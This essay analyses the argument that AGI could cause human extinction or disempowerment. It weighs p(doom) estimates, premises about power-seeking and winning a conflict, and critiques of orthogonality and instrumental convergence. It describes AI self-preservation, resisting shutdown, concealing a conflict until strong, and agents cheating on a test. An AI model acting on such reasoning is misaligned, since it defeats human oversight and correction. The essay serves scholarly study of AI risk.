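# Existential risk from artificial general intelligence: how strong the claim is, and whether the risk could be reduced to zero

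## What is claimed, and what "zero" could mean

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the risk that AI systems able to do most of what human minds can do, and perhaps far more, will cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The scientists who created modern AI disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio take the risk seriously while LeCun thinks it is remote.

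*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) sets out the two routes to catastrophe that writers on the subject usually describe. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Most of the argument about AGI concerns loss of control of systems that nobody has built yet. Scribner notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. The evidence about later systems is therefore indirect, and people weigh it very differently. They also disagree on whether anyone could reduce the risk to zero, partly because they mean different things by "zero".

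### The terms

AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a human, but the threshold varies from writer to writer. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a founder of Google DeepMind, came up with the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures AI on ten broad, equally weighted abilities, using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

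The exact threshold for general intelligence may matter less to the question of risk than it seems. According to Scribner, before an AI could escape control, it would need to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system could have all of these abilities and still fail a test of general intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that AI need not match people at everything to become dangerous (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

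Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Many people who worry about AGI worry mainly that it could lead to superintelligence, since an AI that can do AI research might help build its successors.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, which might be humanity as a whole. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good result, because a system could be aligned with a would-be dictator.

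The safety community is a loose collection of researchers, institutes, funders and laboratory teams working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its members have no common doctrine, and they disagree about whether anyone should work at the companies that build the most capable systems, as some of them do.

### Extinction and disempowerment

Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). It covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added three more: humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology open to it; it reaches that level in a hopelessly flawed way; or it reaches that level without such flaws but later ruins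 its prospects. In one of his flawed futures, machines replace biological minds and build a rich civilisation that nobody enjoys, because the machines are not conscious.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who ever lived afterwards would live badly. That would be about as bad as extinction, even though humanity survived. The corresponding case for AGI is lasting disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in some comfort, but AI systems hold power and humanity cannot take it back.

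Disempowerment is harder to classify than death. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a takeover could not be certain it would last. A takeover that ended after a few years would not have been existential. Replacing humans would not always be an existential catastrophe either, because on Greaves's account an intelligent and sentient successor might carry on most of what made humanity's future valuable. "AI takes over", "everyone dies" and "existential catastrophe" therefore describe three overlapping sets of outcomes, and a person may reasonably give each a different probability.

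### How the claim reached the public

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, drawing on Good, named human extinction as one possible result.

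For decades this was speculation, and respectable scientists treated it as such. Burden et al. recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of such AI, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought together scattered arguments, including the claims that high intelligence can serve almost any goal and that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and to survive. Burden et al. credit the book's publicity and the rapid progress of neural networks after 2012 with drawing talent and money into the field.

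Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. A one-sentence statement from the same year, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose companies were building the technology. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman finds this paradoxical and describes superintelligence as both the signatories' "Holy Grail" and their "cool doomsday scenario".

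Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much stronger claim in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The subject reached a far larger audience a year later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. On the social network X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his case. He considers the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call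 it fake. In this summary, he also argues that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low, as Maxwell reports, but feared later systems that might improve themselves.

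Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Fortune (2026) concludes that the reach and the political climate had changed more than the argument had. That seems right, so the episode is weak evidence about the risk itself. It does show that people close to the work hold such views sincerely enough to state them against their employers' interest. Security specialists were less alarmed. Break-ins by AI agents that summer had helped prompt Coxon to speak, but Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that these were generally security incidents, though he declined to predict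 the future.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI poses an existential risk may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that catastrophe is possible. A stronger one is that its probability is too high to ignore, and the strongest is that catastrophe is likely if AGI or superintelligence arrives on anything like the present course.

One coherent route to catastrophe, with no step known to be impossible, is enough to support the claim that catastrophe is possible. LeCun seems to allow for that possibility, since he calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" rather than impossible. Klainerman comes closer to denying it. He doubts that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. He also calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, though he objects largely to the word "soon".

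"Too high to ignore" combines a probability with a judgement about what probability should move people to act, and people can dispute either. Bostrom bases the judgement on the stakes. An existential catastrophe would destroy the whole future as well as the present, so in his view even a small probability could matter a great deal in practice. Greaves notes that some ethical theories do not count premature extinction as enormously bad, and people who hold them may find Bostrom's reasoning unpersuasive. But people can object to the death of everyone now alive without a theory about future generations. The signatories of the 2023 statement made a "too high to ignore" claim, since they asked for priority and gave no number. Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" also supports a claim of this kind, because it is a minimum and does not commit him to thinking extinction likely.

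Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim, but it applies only if humanity builds superintelligence. They could consistently expect humanity to survive if they expected it not to build superintelligence.

An argument that refutes one of these claims may not affect another. Good evidence that the chance of catastrophe was one in fifty would refute the claim that it is likely, but most people would still not board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Conversely, a vivid and coherent story of how an AI might kill everyone shows that this is possible, but is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

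### What a p(doom) measures

Researchers and executives often give a *p(doom)*, their own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. This is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, like an insurer's figure for house fires, because there are no past AGIs to count. Bostrom describes the relevant probability as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now, a standard that actual people only approximate. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

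The guesses that Scribner collects include about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun refused to name a figure. The guesses differ partly because people disagree and partly because they were estimating different things. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not be extinction. Bostrom reported in 2013 that estimates of 10% to 20% for existential risk from all causes over the century were fairly typical, so those estimates are not comparable to Hinton's, even though the range is the same.

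One person's estimate can also change with the question, even when their views stay the same. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. His estimate for any existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, must be at least as high, because that category includes the death of all humans. The same is true of an estimate that covers a century instead of a decade.

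Estimates of the risk also depend on their assumptions. An unconditional estimate includes the chance that AGI does not arrive in time to do any harm. An estimate that assumes AGI will arrive leaves that chance out and will normally be higher. Two people with identical fears about AGI can therefore give very different figures for the next ten years if one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty. Some estimates account for the efforts people will make to prevent the disaster, while others assume they will make none. People can easily drop or add these conditions when they repeat an estimate. Maxwell's article opens with a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards", whereas Hubinger's post said "more than" 10% over ten years and did not include the condition about safeguards.

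### Three senses of zero

"Zero risk" can mean that the probability is exactly zero, that it is below an agreed threshold, or that the yearly risk shrinks fast enough for the total over all time to stay small.

Taken literally, "zero" means exactly zero. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is still unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Similarly, an AI system might be incapable of ever causing a catastrophe, but the risk is not zero for the people about to switch it on if they have no means of knowing that. Under the ordinary rules for updating probabilities, no later evidence can raise a degree of belief of exactly zero, so that value suits a contradiction better than a forecast about a technology. Bostrom holds that humanity cannot reduce total existential risk to zero, since a physical disturbance that began in a remote galaxy a billion years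 ago might arrive at any moment and destroy everything. Whether the risk from AGI alone could be exactly zero is a separate question, and it would be zero if AGI never existed.

People call an airliner or a bridge safe when its risk is *below an agreed threshold*. Such a threshold requires a number, a period it covers, and some agreement on who may set it for a risk that everyone would bear. Bostrom offers no such number. His rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Under that rule, a lower risk is always better, other things being equal, so there is no threshold at which to stop reducing it. He also warns that a very low estimate may be less reassuring than it looks, because the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis can easily exceed the estimate itself.

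The least familiar sense of "zero" is a risk that is *small in total over all time*, and it may be the most important sense for a technology that stays in the world. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. If it stays fixed at any level above zero, catastrophe becomes practically certain over a long enough time. If it falls quickly enough, the total risk can stay small for ever, although no single year is perfectly safe. If it falls too slowly, catastrophe still becomes nearly certain in the long run.

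Bostrom gives reasons to expect such a fall once humanity has reached technological maturity, meaning control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Settlements in space would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee threats. The last reason assumes that people can trust those advisers. If nearly all the danger from AGI lies in the first few years, the hazard rate could drop steeply afterwards. If instead every new system and every new developer brings a fresh chance of disaster, the rate will fall only if safety improves faster than the number of chances grows.

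## The argument that AGI could destroy or disempower humanity

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have all argued that people could permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Their versions differ in wording and in confidence, but they share four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves at the work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
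2. Developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend.
3. Most goals would give a capable system reason to gain power and to avoid shutdown.
4. A system of this kind could win a conflict with humanity.

Someone who accepts all four should expect a very capable system with the wrong goal to take control eventually and keep it. Yudkowsky explained the motive in his best-known line on the subject, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*: the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

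Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that existential catastrophe may be the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow points out that Bostrom never formulates a careful argument for this and flags most of his claims as speculative. Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI is much more explicit. It considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith uses these three properties instead of the vague threshold of AGI, and puts a probability on each step of his argument. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Bostrom or Carlsmith.

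### Premise 1: more capable than people

Carlsmith starts by noting that people dominate other animals because they plan, learn, communicate and cooperate better, and that physical strength has little to do with it. A machine that did these things better than people might gain more influence over the future than they have.

Few critics of the argument think that machines could never surpass the human brain. They are more likely to dispute how far and how fast machines could surpass it, and in particular whether I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would happen. In a simple model of this dispute, AI capability *I* grows according to d*I*/d*t* = *aI*^*r*, where *a* is a positive constant and *r* measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than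 the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *I* becomes infinite in a finite time. No real process does that, but the early part of the curve is a reasonable model of an explosion. People who expect an explosion think *r* would stay above 1 long enough for AI to far exceed human capability.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not offered evidence to match. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest stage of a process also limits how much the whole can speed up, so experiments or hardware may hold back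 AI research even if thinking gets faster. In several fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear growth in performance.

These points all imply a lower *r*. The chip figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they describe human researchers, who can't be copied, whereas an AI company with one good artificial researcher could run a great many copies of it. But the point about bottlenecks still holds, since even a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips.

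Premise 1 could still be true without an intelligence explosion, since ordinary progress could make AI more capable than people over some decades. An explosion would matter mainly because people would have little time to notice mistakes, and one system might get far ahead of all others before anyone could respond.

### Premise 2: the wrong goals

Philosophers distinguish a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a step towards something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is correct, high intelligence alone would not ensure that a machine was kind.

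*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the claim that intelligent, hostile machines are possible, then proceed as if they had shown that such machines are likely. This criticism applies to some versions of the argument. Developers do not pick a system's goal at random from the many that are possible. As Gallow remarks, a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want any of the other things it might have wanted.

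So premise 2 has to rest on facts about training, which Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet reliably work out the resulting goals from those numbers. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, when the system has options it did not have before. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sweetness instead, and once they had the technology, they made sweeteners with no calories.

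The obvious reply is that evolution had no aim, whereas developers can test a system, look for undesired behaviour and train it again. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may bring their goals closer to human ones than randomly chosen goals would be. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that tests show how a system behaves while people can still correct it, but developers need to know how it will behave when they no longer can. A system that understood its situation would have reason to pass the tests whatever its goals were. This answer is coherent, but it makes good behaviour weak evidence of safety, and anyone who relies on it ought to say what evidence would change their mind.

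### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Another criticism concerns how the first two premises fit together. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis and agree that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They deny that these two claims jointly support the conclusion, because each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". The claim about losing control concerns *general* intelligence, which is the human kind at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

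Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If the machine has general intelligence, it can presumably do what people do, which includes reflecting on a goal and giving it up. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there was no point in it. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how it would become dangerous. Chess programs are already superhuman at chess, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. To work out that it needs more electricity, or that killing its opponent would make winning easier, a program would have to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to do this could also ask whether winning at chess matters. People who fear a vastly improved Go program suppose it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it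 off, but not that some things are more important than Go, a distinction that Müller and Cannon say seems arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could entertain either thought. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard, and the only one it has is its present goal. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its present one. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach unless the maximiser adopted a new goal, it would adopt the new goal to save the paperclips. He suggests that people change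 their aims so readily because they have no clear view of what their final goals are, or whether they have any.

Häggström seems right that a machine could reflect on its goal without revising it, so the argument is not invalid for the reason Müller and Cannon suppose. But he stipulates that his machine has a single fixed goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. This answer defends the thesis by definition and leaves open whether training produces anything with a fixed final goal. Häggström also leaves some questions about moral realism unsettled. If some moral truths would motivate any mind able to grasp them, a superintelligence might become good by thinking.

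Even if machines did revise their goals, that would be little comfort, because nobody knows what new goals they would adopt. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, without endorsing them. They also think that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and that the stakes justify investigating the risk even if their criticism is correct.

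### Premise 3: most goals reward power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom's examples of such means are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates self-preservation with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

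By the same reasoning, agents can come into conflict even when their goals look compatible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each person still has reason to want control of everything. But the essay adds that an agent with an easily satisfied goal, or one that cares only about the near future, may have no reason to control much.

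Gallow examines the claim most closely. He first distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates: that power or money would be *useful* to an agent that had them, and that the agent would be *rational to pursue* them. The first does not imply the second. Most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, but hardly any of them try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and probably fail. An argument about what an AI will do has to show that it would be rational for the AI to pursue power.

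Gallow tests that claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He represents her desires as a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for those she prefers. He then draws the function at random and asks what a perfectly rational Sia would choose. If she has *n* acts available, blind guessing would give each a probability of 1/*n*. An act counts as convergent, in a weak sense, if the probability that she chooses it is greater than 1/*n*.

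Keeping her desires as they are is one act that passes. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and later choose freely between outcomes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep them, because she then gets whichever of two outcomes she likes better instead of one fixed outcome. In the simplest case, the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Two of the three are available only if she keeps her desires, so she keeps them two times in three. Sia also tends to prefer acts that leave more choices open. If she can take a prize now or wait and choose among nine others, she should take the first only when it is the best of the ten, which happens one time in ten. She is also somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less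 to chance.

Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, better cognition, better technology or more resources. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, so random desires favour it. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He thinks the biases he did find support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

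Gallow's result depends on complete ignorance of what the AI wants, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out. Companies will train systems to carry out long, open-ended and profitable projects, and resources and continued operation probably help with those far more often than with random goals. But training should also make the intended goals likelier, which weakens the case for existential risk. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that an AI might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. States seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, in part because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

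Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that under certain symmetry conditions most reward functions favour policies that keep more options open. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. Gallow's roulette example suggests one problem, which is that having more options is not the same as having power. Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to the informal arguments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Fear of power-seeking AI rests on a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which AI systems would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he argues that no leading defence establishes a version that strong.

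Even the item that Gallow found best supported is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to pursue any goal it still has. They may well be right about what rationality *requires*, but a machine could still protect its goals, and Gallow's probabilities are unchanged. Nate Sharadin raises a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of two leading accounts supports the dangerous kind of convergence.

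Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the premise. Tarsney uses decision theory to formalise the idea of convergence and finds at least some truth in it. Its predictive value may be limited, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about the agent's final goals. But it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, premise 3 is stronger for the very capable systems that the argument is about than for the modest systems that people can study safely. Good behaviour by a system with no chance of taking over would then be only limited evidence of how a system with such a chance would behave.

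On balance, the claim about "most goals" seems too strong. The philosophical arguments support the narrower claim that a system with an ambitious long-term goal and a realistic prospect of overwhelming power would have reason to seek that power. Whether training will produce such goals is again a question for premise 2.

### Whether an AI can want anything

This argument assumes that an AI has goals. Most technology does its job without having goals, and Gallow finds it reasonable to ask why a superintelligence could not play chess, manage money and direct air traffic in the same way, though he sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument. In the subtitle of *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers that it wants "nothing much".

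The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers used to object that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone, and that it was not at all clear that it had any. He made this argument to Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now classes his old arguments as "layer-1", meaning that they are among the first to occur to people and already have well-known replies. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He remains very uncertain about the size of the risk and says he is not trying to persuade anyone of a particular position.

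What changed his mind about wants was partly a definition. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes him as meaning no felt urge, only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". On this definition Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". He points to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on a cybersecurity test, with some tasks that were impossible, looked persistently for ways to cheat. Cheung writes Gowers's reasoning as a chain:

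*P*(doom) = *P*(*W*) × *P*(*K* | *W*) × *P*(*A* | *K*, *W*)

*W* means that AI has wants, *K* means that it wants to kill everyone, and *A* means that it is able to kill everyone. The second factor is the probability of *K* if *W* is true, and the third is the probability of *A* if *W* and *K* are both true.

The definition answers the objection that Gowers once held, because a lack of feelings does not make a machine safer if it behaves exactly as if it wanted to survive. But *W* is nearly certain only because the definition is so broad. A chess program wants to win in this sense, yet it has never caused trouble outside the game. An agent that works persistently at cheating on one test clearly has an aim, though perhaps not one that reaches beyond the test. Premise 3 needs aims that extend far into the future and are hard to satisfy, so almost all of the uncertainty moves into the second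 factor. A weaker version of Boudry's view, that AI systems will want only small and short-lived things, could still be true.

*K* is also too narrow. An AI with a different goal might kill people as a side effect, or disempower them without killing anyone.

The charge of anthropomorphism has more force against some of the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two scholarly databases in September 2024. None of the four premises mentions consciousness, but a considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, and one held that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers conclude that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail, and that the papers seldom discuss infrastructure, politics or the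 power of large technology companies. But they note that most of this debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, so their sample leaves out much of the strongest work.

### Premise 4: winning a conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a strong chess engine. An amateur can confidently predict that the engine will win but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. They think the same is true of a superintelligence that wanted people out of the way, and that asking for its exact method misses the point. An AI could also copy itself, work without rest and act in many places at once.

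The chess analogy leaves out that people start with all the armies, factories and power stations, whereas chess players start with equal forces. Even a brilliant player can lose when starting without a queen, and how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources is an empirical question. Chess also favours intelligence unusually strongly, because the whole board is visible and the rules never change. However, people are already giving AI systems money, tools and access to computer networks because it is profitable. By the time of any conflict, AI systems might control much of what people control today, and they might conceal the conflict until they were in a strong position.

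*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the whole sequence. For an AI's harmful act to cause existential catastrophe, the harm must spread, people must fail to stop it, and the survivors must be unable to recover, and each of these needs its own argument. The paper describes the balance between AI and its overseers as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*), where *C*_AI(*t*) is what AI systems can do at time *t* and *C*_control(*t*) is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The two quantities have no common unit, so the formula cannot yield a number. The paper adds that a widening gap need not mean danger if the safeguards still have a margin, and that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe.

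Premise 4 has to be stronger to support extinction than to support disempowerment. People live almost everywhere and in very different circumstances, so an argument that AGI would cause extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. Disempowerment requires only that survivors could never regain control, and a much less thorough victory might be enough for that.

### Routes that need no single power-seeking system

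Someone who rejected premise 3 altogether could still think that AI might end human control of the world. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematics for AI safety, classify the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. The classes depend on who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals, or an AI system itself. A case that fits several classes goes in the first one listed. Killing nearly everyone counts as intentional even if the plan was to kill only some people.

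A story illustrates each class. In the story where nobody intends to kill, machines gradually take over production and politics by legal means until the economy no longer provides for people. In the story about states, governments hand their defences to automated systems with fixed triggers, and a minor violation escalates faster than any leader can stop it. In the story about institutions, companies become self-sufficient through robotics and end up in armed conflict with governments. In the story about individuals, a small group that wants everyone dead uses AI to plan the attack. The story about AI itself is the only one in which a system seeks its own survival and power, and even there it depends at first on human allies.

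The classification covers every case by definition, so its completeness is no evidence of how likely any class is, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. The stories are long chains of events, such as robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030 in the unintentional story, and any long chain is improbable in its details. But a class can be much more probable than the story that illustrates it, since the class includes every other way of reaching the same end. The paper is mainly useful for showing that a perfect solution to misalignment would not bring the risk to zero, because survival requires avoiding all five classes. AI that did what its owners wanted could still be used by a state at war or a murderous sect.

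Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk builds up from harms that are serious but not existential on their own, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption. These harms interact and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, work on present harms is also work on existential risk, although many people treat the two as competing priorities.

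It is plausible that accumulating troubles could cause a severe crisis, but much less clear that they could cause an existential one. Societies have often collapsed, and people have usually rebuilt something in the same place. To be existential, an accumulative catastrophe would have to be global and prevent recovery, and explaining how troubles pile up does not by itself establish either condition.

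Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how humanity could lose power gradually, without any AI system planning it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and some degree of consent. If AI did the work, fought the wars and produced the culture, institutions could prosper without people and would have less reason to look after them. Each step might be reasonable for whoever took it, because a firm or state that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. Making each AI system obey its owner would do little to prevent this.

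Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and objected, their usual means of objecting would weaken together. A strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the strikers, and those who own the machines can use their wealth to gain political influence and favourable laws. This seems the strongest part of their case, and it does not depend on any exotic claim about machine minds. The weakest part is the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Gradual disempowerment would be existential only if people had no realistic way to regain control, and a slow process gives them more chances to preserve one.

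### Which premises carry the most weight

The argument about a single power-seeking system depends mostly on premises 2 and 3 together. It requires that training produce a goal that is unintended, long-term, hard to satisfy, and strong enough to outweigh the system's other goals. Orthogonality shows that such a goal is possible, but Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms suggest that it does not follow from intelligence alone. Philosophical argument probably cannot take the question much further, but experiments can. Researchers can train models in known ways, observe which goals they act on in unfamiliar situations, and give them opportunities to resist shutdown or acquire resources. Tarsney's result limits what such experiments can establish, because researchers cannot safely test systems that have a good chance of gaining absolute power.

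Premise 1 is the easiest to check. Capability tests provide direct evidence about it, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research provide evidence about the chance of an intelligence explosion. Steady progress despite heavy use of AI in research would support Thorstad's view, while shortening doubling times would support Good's.

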